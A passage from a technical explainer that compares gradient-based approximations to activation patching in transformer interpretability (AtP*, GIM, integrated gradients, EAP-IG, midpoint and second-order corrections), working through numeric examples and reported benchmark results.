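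A gradient of zero is correct for patching either score alone, and AtP*'s correction would also give zero for a key that changes only one of the two scores. The estimate is wrong only when a patch changes both scores, as a new query can. For example, if both scores are 8 above the third and a new query lowers both by 10, the output falls by 0.79, but the linear estimate is a change of −0.002. The two positions together behave like one saturated position, and AtP*'s correction for queries solves this case.

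GIM instead changes the gradient for the scores. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more equal. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The larger third weight raises the gradient for the first score from 0.005 to 0.031 (ignoring the constant factor of ½ from dividing the scores). This makes it easier to detect that the first two positions are useful.

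Edin and colleagues chose this technique by experiment rather than deriving it. They picked the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER (fact checking) and HateXplain (hate speech), two datasets they also used to test token attributions.

To look for self-repair in real models, they took the attention patterns with the greatest influence on the output and kept those where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gⱼ. Every input had such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and using the higher temperature gave a better estimate of the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists. But they selected cases that already met the proposition's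 condition, so the test doesn't show how much of a typical attribution error the mechanism causes.

### Double counting in products

In the earlier example with X = 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query Q was 12, the key K was 15, and the linear estimate for QK was 360 instead of 180. The reason is the product rule, which gives a derivative with respect to X of

4·15 + 12·5 = 120.

Each term accounts for the full 180 when multiplied by 3. One term comes from changing Q while K is fixed, and the other comes from changing K while Q is fixed.

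GIM divides the gradient by two at every such product, which gives exactly 180 here. In general, if the contrasting value is r times the original, the true change is (1 + r)/2 times the linear estimate, so halving is exact only when r = 0. When r is close to 1, the factor is close to 1 and the ordinary gradient is nearly right. For example, lowering X from 3 to 2.9 changes QK by −11.8. The ordinary gradient gives −12, while halving it gives −6.

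One component usually supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is more like the second case. Edin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that dividing by two is too crude when a component affects the query much more than the key, or the reverse. Halving is also wrong for a patch to a value vector when the attention weights stay fixed, because the ordinary gradient through the product of weights and values is already exact.

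### Normalization

RMSNorm divides the residual stream by its root mean square, so changing one contribution rescales all the others. Suppose one component contributes (3, 0) and another (0, 4). The root mean square of their sum, (3, 4), is 3.54, and the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). Removing the second component leaves (3, 0), which has a root mean square of 2.12 and normalizes to (1.41, 0). The first entry rises by 0.57 even though the first component's contribution did not change.

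For a vector x with d entries and root mean square ρ, the Jacobian of RMSNorm without its learned scale is

J = (1/ρ)(I − xxᵀ/(dρ²)).

The second term accounts for the change in ρ. GIM omits it by treating ρ as a constant in the backward pass; researchers also use freezing as a general way to make a network linear. For the removal of (0, 4), the results are:

| Calculation | Change in first entry | Change in second entry |
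|---|---|---|
| True change | +0.57 | −1.13 |
| Ordinary gradient | +0.54 | −0.41 |
| Gradient with ρ fixed | 0 | −1.13 |

The ordinary gradient predicts the rescaling of the first entry well but misses most of the decrease in the second. Fixing ρ gives the second entry exactly but omits the rescaling of the first. If the metric is the sum of the two entries, the true change is −0.57. The ordinary gradient gives +0.14, which has the wrong sign, and the version with ρ fixed gives −1.13, about twice the true change.

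When a patch replaces the whole stream with another vector of the same length, fixing the denominator ρ works better than using the ordinary gradient. For a patch from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), it gives the exact change. The ordinary gradient includes the effect of adding the new vector but misses the effect of removing the old one, because Jx = 0. Nanda recommended fixing the denominator for large patches because the two activations probably have similar lengths but may point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues expected this to help most with patches to the residual stream, but left testing it to future work.

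### What each part of GIM contributes

GIM applies all three changes in the same backward pass. It uses a softmax temperature of 2, keeps the normalization fixed, and divides gradients by two at the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two branches in gated MLP layers. The forward passes and patch directions are the same as in attribution patching, so GIM takes about the same amount of compute.

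Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time and repeated the token-replacement test on five models and six datasets. Averaging their scores gives:

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without fixed normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without division by two | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |

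The softmax temperature barely matters here, even though attention self-repair is the paper's main new finding. Most of the improvement comes from the other two changes, which Edin and colleagues took from earlier work. They ran this comparison on token attributions because it needs less compute, and they expect the results to carry over to circuits, where the temperature could matter more.

### Cancelling direct and indirect effects

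A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, its total effect is 1. A linear approximation that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimate of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. The component may then rank too low for anyone to check it.

AtP* addresses this with GradDrop. For each of the model's L layers, the program sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and computes a new estimate Δ̂_ℓ, which leaves out every path through layer ℓ. The final score for a prompt pair is

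1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |Δ̂_ℓ|.

Suppose the component above is in layer 1 of a five-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 4. Dropping layer 1 gives 0, because the component's output goes through that layer. Dropping layer 2, 3 or 5 gives 0.1 each, and dropping layer 4 gives 10. The score is (0.3 + 10)/4 = 2.6. This overestimates the component's effect, but it is high enough for the component to be checked by activation patching. For a component with only a direct effect of 1, the score is 4/4 = 1, the same as the plain estimate.

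Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop should rarely do much harm. Most components' effects don't depend on most layers, so most terms in the average equal the plain estimate, and the average can be much larger only if strong paths cancel. GradDrop's disadvantage is that it needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

The AtP* paper looked for cancellation among the neurons of Pythia-12B by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For the three most serious underestimates that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. A ratio of 12.2 means that indirect effects offset most of the direct effect. But the neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, such as two indirect paths that cancel each other.

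Cancellation can also occur within one activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an activation's change is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a single direction in the final activation so that copying it from another movie review would change the model's answer. Copying this direction had 3.0 times the effect of copying the whole activation, so the rest must contribute about −2.0 times the whole activation's effect. GradDrop can't reveal this cancellation, because both parts travel along the same path.

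### AtP* on Pythia models

In tests on Pythia models, Kramár and colleagues needed fewer forward passes to find the most important nodes with both corrections than with plain AtP.

The correction for queries and keys made the biggest difference to attention nodes. On the prompt about cities and countries, it moved up many of the queries and keys that plain AtP had ranked too low in Pythia-12B. GradDrop helped most with a few neurons that AtP had severely underestimated. Both versions needed much less compute to find 90% of the important nodes than to find all of them.

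GradDrop helped less when averaging over many prompt pairs, such as 120 IOI pairs built from six names. Cancellation depends on the exact prompt, so a neuron that AtP misses on one pair usually has a larger estimate on others. The AtP* paper therefore recommends full AtP* for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons.

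### GIM on circuits and on single components

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which replaces everything outside a circuit and measures how well the circuit still performs the task, Edin and colleagues used GIM's gradients in place of the ordinary ones in edge attribution patching. The benchmark's CPR scores, averaged over the models for each task, were:

| Task | EAP | EAP with integrated gradients | EAP with GIM |
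|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (four models) | 0.90 | 2.19 | 2.59 |
| Arithmetic (one model) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Simple multiple choice (three models) | 1.11 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| School science (three results) | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.80 |
| Average of all 11 results | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

GIM beat plain EAP on every combination of model and task. Exact edge patching was feasible for three of these combinations, and GIM beat it on two and nearly matched it on the third (2.24 and 2.30).

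However, CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the full model, and a score of 2.13 means that these circuits did so by a wide margin. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model's behaviour, GIM was only about as good as EAP with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, which improves CPR but not CMD.

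Zhang and Wang reached the opposite conclusion when they patched attention heads one at a time. GIM had a significantly larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They also measured how many of the five most important heads each method identified. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Model and task | AtP error | GIM error | Top heads found by AtP | Top heads found by GIM |
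|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.07 | 54.71 | 87.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 41.35 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.53 | 25.65 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 71.35 | 46.2 | 24.4 |

GIM found fewer of the top five or top ten heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged, so the problem is more than a wrong scale. Halving can change the ranking because some paths pass through more products than others. An effect is halved once if it goes through a later head's values and twice if it goes through that head's queries.

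The difference in aims explains part of this conflict. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, removing either position with weight 0.5 has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Scoring each of these positions zero gives the correct effect of removing one, and dividing the joint effect between them gives the correct effect of removing both, but no single set of scores gives the correct effect in both cases.

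Products show the same conflict. Suppose two components contribute 2.9 and 0.1 to X = 3 in the earlier example. With its halved gradients, GIM scores them 174 and 6, which add up to 180, the effect of removing both. But removing only the small component has an effect of 11.8, about twice its GIM score. A circuit test replaces thousands of edges at once, so it makes sense that GIM does better on circuit tests than when only one head changes.

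But this doesn't show that GIM estimates joint effects accurately. The direct comparison with joint effects covered only pairs of attention scores within one head. CPR tests whether the highest-ranked edges form a strong circuit, and a method can find such edges without correctly estimating the size of any joint effect. A better test would be to patch groups of heads together and compare the results with GIM's scores for those groups.

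The two papers may also have tested different versions of GIM. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation, but they describe only a change to the softmax and don't mention fixed normalization or division by two. They reimplemented AtP* from its paper, but they say it linearizes the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly. Zhang and Wang also patched head outputs, which AtP*'s correction for queries and keys doesn't affect.

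Their own results aren't entirely consistent either. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, the error for attention heads was 4.4% for plain attribution patching, 2.9% for their version of AtP* and 2.6% for GIM. These figures are close to the median errors over all heads that they report elsewhere, while the 12 unfavourable results are for the five most important heads. GIM may therefore give better estimates for a typical head but worse ones for the most important heads.

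Zhang and Wang's results favour plain attribution patching over GIM for predicting the effect of patching a single head, but GIM has the better record for choosing the edges of a circuit, at least by CPR. Edin and colleagues also say that the choice of method should depend on the causal question. GIM assumes that a perturbation always changes all the interacting attention scores, which they acknowledge may be false for some inputs and models.

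## Integrated gradients and other averages along a path

GIM changes how the gradient passes through certain operations. Integrated gradients (IG) keeps the ordinary gradient but averages it over many points between a baseline and the input. Two quite different methods apply this averaging inside a network. One interpolates a single component's activation between its original and patched values, and converges to the exact effect of that patch. The other interpolates the whole input and scores every edge at once.

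### Derivation

Let x̄ be the baseline and x the input. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x̄ + t(x − x̄) moves along the straight line between them, and the metric along the line is

m(t) = M(x̄ + t(x − x̄)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, m(1) − m(0) is the integral of the slope m′(t). The chain rule splits this slope into one term per input:

m′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∂M/∂xᵢ.

IG integrates each term separately:

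IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂xᵢ(x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

Adding up the terms gives back the integral of m′(t), so

Σᵢ IGᵢ = M(x) − M(x̄).

This proves completeness. The proof also holds for ReLU networks if the line crosses their kinks only at isolated points.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Gradient times input gave 0 because it uses only the slope at x = 2.

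Because the attributions add up to a known total, they can also be summed by group. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score for one molecule, and all other pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This led to the discovery that the architecture didn't fully combine atom and atom-pair features.

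### The number of steps

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points. *Axiomatic Attribution* uses the points t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. The midpoint rule uses the middle of each step instead. For M(x) = x³ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the correct attribution is 1, and the two rules give:

| Points | End of each step | Middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
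| 10 | 1.155 | 0.9975 |
| 20 | 1.076 | 0.9994 |
| 100 | 1.015 | 0.99998 |

The error of the first rule is roughly (m′(1) − m′(0))/(2m), so ten times as many points reduce it by a factor of ten. The midpoint rule's error falls as 1/m², so the same increase reduces it by a factor of a hundred. Getting within 5% here takes 31 points with the first rule and three with the midpoint rule.

ReLU networks don't reliably show this advantage, because their slope can jump anywhere within a step. With the end-of-step rule, five points give 0.8 for the ReLU example above and 25 points give 0.96.

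*Axiomatic Attribution* found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5% in most of its applications, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. It recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with M(x) − M(x̄) and adding points if they differ. A mismatch proves that there are too few points, but errors in different attributions can cancel in the sum, so a match is weaker evidence that there are enough.

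### Axioms

*Axiomatic Attribution* argues for IG mainly from properties that any attribution method should have. Its reason is that a bad result in an experiment can come from the method, from the model, or from unnatural inputs in the test, and none of the experiments it considered could separate these causes. Besides completeness, it lists five properties:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and baseline differ in one entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a nonzero attribution.
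- Sensitivity(b), or dummy: an entry that never affects the function gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Linearity: the attributions for af₁ + bf₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂.
- Symmetry: two entries with interchangeable roles in the function get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

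Completeness implies sensitivity(a), because when the input and baseline differ in only one entry, that entry has to account for the whole change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates linearity with voting ensembles, arguing that if an ensemble's output is a weighted sum of its members' outputs, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of its members' attributions.

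DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance because average slopes don't obey the chain rule. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are equal whenever x₂ ≥ 0. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, IG attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), attributions that depend on the implementation may carry information about the architecture. This dependence isn't obviously a fault for someone who studies a network's internal mechanism.

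### Interactions and the choice of path

Attributions computed along any path from the baseline to the input satisfy completeness, because the fundamental theorem applies to every path, but the path affects how the total is divided among the inputs. For M = xy, suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 3). On the straight line, the derivative with respect to x is y, which averages 1.5, so x gets 2·1.5 = 3 and y also gets 3. If x moves first, the derivative with respect to x is zero because y is still zero, so x gets nothing. The derivative with respect to y is then 2 as y moves from 0 to 3, so y gets all 6. If y moves first, x gets all 6.

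The straight line is the only single path that satisfies the symmetry axiom. On any other path, one variable is ahead of another for some stretch. The proof in *Axiomatic Attribution* constructs a function that behaves like a product of the two variables on that stretch and is constant elsewhere. The variable that is ahead gets less credit, although both play the same role in the function.

Methods other than IG can still satisfy the axioms. *Axiomatic Attribution* cites a theorem by Friedman (2004) that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, but this is true only if averages over several paths count as path methods. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over every order in which the inputs could change one at a time, and it also satisfies symmetry. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the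 smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input ½. *Axiomatic Attribution* says that choosing between these answers seems somewhat subjective.

Later papers derive IG from other combinations of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these derivations strengthen the case for IG, but points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

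### Baselines

An input that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero, so IG still can't highlight a black ball if the baseline is black. The baseline can also hide a real effect. In the ReLU example at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, but a baseline of 1.5 gives 0 because f is flat between 1.5 and 2.

*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions describe the output itself instead of a difference. It also recommends that the baseline contain no signal. For example, a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly describe the microscope. For images, the paper suggests a black image or noise, although black may give cleaner edges. For text, it suggests an all-zero embedding, because training tends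 to give unimportant words small embeddings.

Normalization makes the zero embedding a problematic baseline for many transformers. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), and (0.3, 0.4) into almost exactly the same vector. If a layer starts by normalizing the embedding, shrinking the embedding has practically no effect on that layer until the embedding is nearly zero, when the normalized vector suddenly drops to zero. Evenly spaced points along the path can miss this drop entirely. Residual connections and position vectors complicate this, since the embedding also reaches later layers directly, but the risk of missing the drop is a good reason to check completeness.

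Patching experiments use the activations from a contrasting prompt as the baseline, rather than a signal-free one. The attributions then explain the difference between the two prompts, so anything the prompts share gets no attribution.

### The impossibility theorem

The axioms don't guarantee that attributions predict how a model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing about a model's behaviour in some cases. The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a "moderately rich" class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

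IG attributions don't determine how a small change in x₁ would affect the model's output. Suppose a function g depends only on x₁ and equals zero at both the baseline and the input. By the dummy axiom, every other feature gets zero attribution for g, and by completeness x₁ does too. Linearity then implies that f + g has the same attributions as f, even though g can have any slope at the input.

For example, let f(x) = x/2, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and let

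g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 1.5).

This g rises from 0 to 1 between x = 1 and x = 1.5, then returns to 0 at x = 2. Both f and f + g have an attribution of 1. But near x = 2, f rises by 0.5 per unit, while f + g falls by 1.5. Anyone who uses the attribution to guess whether a small increase in x raises the output will make the same guess for both functions and be wrong about one of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to predicting local behaviour, identifying spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They advise defining the task first, because once it is defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. In the example, evaluating the model at 2.1 gives the answer directly.

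A defender of IG can reply that trained networks aren't adversarial functions. The theorem rules out a guarantee for the whole class, but a method may still work well on the models people use. That has to be tested for each use, and results so far are mixed. In the token-replacement tests by Edin and colleagues, IG did much better than gradient times input on Gemma-2 and clearly worse on Qwen-2.5.

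Completeness is still useful despite the theorem. If only one feature differs from the baseline, completeness means that its attribution equals the exact effect of changing it from its baseline value to its actual value.

### One component's own patch

That is the situation in activation patching. Let the path run from a component's activation a to its contrasting value a + δ, while everything upstream stays as the original input left it. Then

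∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt = M(a + δ) − M(a) = Δ.

With enough points, IG along this path gives the same result as activation patching. When the input to a sigmoid moves from 8 to 0, the true change in output is −0.500. Attribution patching gives −0.003, while IG, averaging the slope at ten midpoints, gives −0.500.

Averaging along a path takes a lot of compute, because each component needs its own path and each point on the path takes a forward and a backward pass. Those two passes take about as much compute as three forward passes, so ten points take about 30 times as much as the single forward pass that measures Δ directly. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points per attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. If the aim is only to learn a component's total effect, patching it takes less compute and has no approximation error.

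IG is useful when the effect has to be divided among parts of the component. For example, if an SAE has split an activation into features, the IG scores for the features and the SAE's error add up to the exact effect of patching the whole activation. However, as with xy earlier, a feature's score may not match the effect of patching that feature alone.

Zhang and Wang tested IG with ten points on attention heads. The table gives the error for the five most important heads, in percent, first for attribution patching and then for IG:

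| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1 → 3.3 | 44.1 → 33.0 | |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 → 17.3 | 35.7 → 24.6 | 68.7 → 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 → 3.2 | | 41.6 → 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 → 6.6 | | 51.7 → 40.6 |

IG always helps, but errors of 30% to 64% are surprising for a method that should converge to the exact effect. More points don't seem to reduce the error. On Pythia-410M and IOI, Zhang and Wang report an error of 18.8% using about 40 backward passes per head, no better than with ten points. On all three factual tasks, their multi-step second-order method also ends within half a percentage point of IG. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the exact effect, they have probably converged to something else. For instance, the estimates and the exact measurements may have covered different token positions.

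### The midpoint gradient

With only one point, the midpoint rule becomes

Δ ≈ ∇M(a + δ/2)·δ.

Attribution patching takes the gradient at a, so the leading term in its error is the quadratic term ½ δᵀHδ. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of the path instead cancels this term because, to leading order, the midpoint gradient overestimates the slope on one half of the path by as much as it underestimates it on the other. The remaining error shrinks as the cube of the patch's length.

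The midpoint rule is exact for quadratic functions. For a², a patch that moves a from 3 to 0 changes the output by −9. The slope at the midpoint is 3, so the rule gives −9, whereas the slope at the starting point gives −18. For a sigmoid whose input moves from 2 to 0, the rule gives −0.393, which is much closer to the true change of −0.381 than attribution patching's −0.210. The rule is less accurate when most of the path is flat. From 8 to 0, it gives −0.141, but the true change is −0.500.

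The quadratic term cancels only when the whole patch δ is applied. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that applying only a part v of δ leaves an error of ½ vᵀH(v − δ). In the xy example, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 3) gives a midpoint gradient of (1.5, 1), so the estimated change is 3 + 3 = 6, which is exact. For moving x alone, the same gradient gives an estimate of 3, but the true change is 0 because y is still zero.

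The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends of the path instead of using the slope at the midpoint. In the earlier chain with M = 15x₀², attribution patching estimated 90 for the step from 3 to 4 and −120 for the step back. Averaging 90 and 120 gives 105, the exact size of the change. For a³ from 1 to 2, the true change is 7. The trapezoid rule gives 7.5 and the midpoint rule gives 6.75, so their errors are +0.5 and −0.25. In general, the midpoint error is about half as large as the trapezoid error and has the opposite sign.

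Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this prediction on real models. They patched the final activation at the last token position, where copying in the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Their test sets contained every prompt pair in both directions, so averaging ordinary attribution patching over a set is equivalent to the trapezoid rule. Across thirteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the midpoint and trapezoid errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero. The median ratio of the midpoint error to the trapezoid error was −0.52. Simpson's rule, which adds two thirds of the midpoint estimate to one third of the trapezoid estimate, was nearly always more accurate than either.

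The midpoint estimates were accurate, with median errors between 0.05% and 3.8% depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B, analysed separately, had a median error of 6.1%. It uses a tanh function to keep its logits between −30 and 30, and without this cap the error fell to 3.3%. But the final activation is the easiest place for a linear approximation, since only the last normalization, the unembedding and any such cap come after it. The results don't establish that the midpoint gradient is equally accurate for early layers, where a patch also changes later attention weights.

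### Integrated gradients for edges

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids the cost of separate paths by moving the whole input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it to deal with zero gradients. Let e be the token embeddings of the original prompt and e′ those of the contrasting prompt. The program runs the model on m blends of the two and averages the gradient at the input of each component v:

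Δ̂(u→v) = (u′ − u)·(1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂x_v, taken on the input e′ + (k/m)(e − e′).

All edges share these runs, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of edges. With five blends, the runs take about as much compute as 17 forward passes, compared with four for plain EAP.

The blends also make the KL divergence usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero on the original input but generally not on a blend. In the earlier example, where the KL divergence rises by 0.33, plain attribution patching gives an estimate of zero and five blends give 0.25. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often judge a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, so with this metric the scores are also based on the same quantity as the test. The paper adds that the method needs a contrasting prompt whose tokens line up with the original's.

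EAP-IG doesn't converge to the exact effect of patching an edge, however many blends it uses. One reason is that activations don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Suppose a = e² and M = a², and e moves from 2 to 0. The true change in M is −16, and integrating along a's own path gives −16. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a, which is −4, by the gradient 2a averaged over evenly spaced values of e. That average is 8/3, so the score is −10.7. (Plain attribution patching gives −32.)

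The other reason is that the rest of the activations move too. Suppose M is the product of two activations, and patching changes them from 2 and 3 to zero. Patching either one alone changes M by −6, which plain attribution patching predicts exactly. EAP-IG gives each one a score of −3, and the scores add up to −6, the effect of patching both. In this example, EAP-IG divides up a joint effect, much as GIM does, although Edin and colleagues describe EAP-IG as estimating the effect of perturbing each edge individually.

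For such products, averaging the gradient is more flexible than GIM's division by two, because the average depends on how far X moves. In the earlier query–key example, halving the gradient gave the correct effect of lowering X from 3 to 0, but only about half the effect of lowering it from 3 to 2.9. The average gradient gives the correct effect in both cases.

The blends are artificial inputs, though. Syed and colleagues suspected that averages of two token embeddings were abnormal inputs for the model and caused large errors in EAP. EAP-IG computes nearly all of its gradients at such averages.

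### Performance on circuits

Edin and colleagues found that EAP-IG's average CPR on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark was between that of plain EAP and that of GIM. Averaging along the path helped much more on IOI than on simple multiple choice.

Most of a straight path can still lie where the model's response is flat. *EAP-GP* (2025) reduces the effect of this saturation by using a path adapted to the model instead. Some of its scores are below, in percent. They presumably measure how much of the full model's performance the circuit keeps.

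| Task | Edges removed | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.2% | 55.6 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| IOI | 98.0% | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 99.2% | 90.2 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 98.0% | 97.1 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Country–capital | 99.2% | 44.0 | 74.9 | 83.5 |
| Country–capital | 98.0% | 78.1 | 88.2 | 91.3 |

The choice of gradients matters most for very small circuits. On the country–capital task, EAP-IG gains 31 points over EAP when the circuit keeps 0.8% of the edges, and EAP-GP gains another 9. With 2% of the edges, the gains are 10 and 3 points. On IOI, the three methods are close, and EAP is slightly ahead of EAP-IG with 2% of the edges. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG overtakes EAP-GP as the circuits grow.

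Many of these differences are small enough for the choice of prompts to matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Peyrard and Portet treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and study this effect for EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang cite the paper as evidence that the results are unstable when prompts and hyperparameters vary.

Adding points to the path can't remove this instability, because it comes from averaging the scores over a limited number of prompt pairs and then keeping only the highest. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and each score varies independently between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weaker edge then ranks above the stronger one about 24% of the time with 25 pairs and about 0.2% of the time with 400. If the cutoff for the circuit lies between the two edges, a researcher with 25 pairs will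 fairly often include the wrong one, even if every score is exact.

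## Second-order corrections and corrections from exact measurements

The leading term in the error of attribution patching is ½ δᵀHδ. A program can calculate this term and add it to the estimate. It can also measure the effects of a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the other components.

### Hessian-vector products

To get the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ without forming H, the program holds δ fixed, treats ∇M(a)·δ as a new scalar function of a, and computes its gradient:

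Hδ = ∇(∇M(a)·δ).

Take M = x²y at (1, 2), with δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2xy, x²), so ∇M·δ = 2xy + x². Differentiating this gives (2y + 2x, 2x), which is (6, 2) at this point. The dot product with δ is δᵀHδ = 8. The corrected estimate is

Δ̂_HVP = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

which gives 5 + 4 = 9. The true change is 10, and attribution patching alone gives 5.

Pearlmutter (1994) reports in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* that an exact Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes about as much computation as a gradient. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) note in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that people still often think HVPs take too much computation to be practical. Zhang and Wang found that the correction made attribution patching take 2.8 to 2.9 times as long. On Pythia-2.8B, the time per prompt rose from 3.1 to 8.9 seconds.

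### One product for many components

These times cover all components together, but a single HVP for all of them doesn't give the right correction for each one. If δ contains every component's patch, the part of δᵀHδ that belongs to component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The second term consists of interactions, which have no effect when only component i changes. For example, let M = a₁a₂, with both activations moving from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes M by −1, which attribution patching predicts exactly. The shared HVP changes each estimate to −0.5, so they add up to −1, the effect of patching both. The shared HVP therefore divides a joint effect between the components, as EAP-IG does.

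The interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. In a later paper with Minxing Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and Wang compared the two on the IOI task in Qwen3-8B. They divided the square root of the sum of the squared interactions by the component's curvature. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152.

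Random signs can remove the interactions on average. The program multiplies each δⱼ by +1 or −1 at random, computes the HVP, and multiplies component i's result by the sign used for δᵢ. If a component has a curvature of 2 and an interaction of 3 with one other component, the result is 5 or −1 with equal probability, which averages to 2. But for a head with a ratio of 77.2, reducing the noise to the size of the curvature takes about 6,000 such HVPs, while patching all 1,152 heads exactly takes 1,152 forward passes.

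Computing a separate HVP for each component avoids the interactions but is slower than exact patching. In one of the later paper's tests, an HVP took about as long as 15 exact patches. Part of this gap arose because the patches ran in batches and the HVPs ran one at a time. Even without batching, an exact patch takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass.

It isn't clear whether Zhang and Wang used one shared HVP for all components or a separate HVP for each head in their main benchmark. In an appendix, they describe a shared HVP and say this is why HVPs are feasible for models with 8 billion parameters when integrated gradients (IG) isn't. But in the benchmark, they count ten backward passes per head both for IG with ten points and for the HVP correction with five sub-steps. With a separate path for each head, both methods would need similar amounts of compute. The small errors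 they report for many single heads suggest separate HVPs.

### Overshoot and sub-steps

The second-order correction assumes that the curvature at the start of the patch continues along the whole path. Suppose the input to a sigmoid moves from 2 to −6. The true change in output is −0.878, and the linear estimate of −0.840 happens to be close. At 2, the curve is getting steeper in the direction of the patch. Extending this curvature over a distance of 8 adds −2.56, so the second-order estimate is −3.40, although a sigmoid's output can't change by more than 1.

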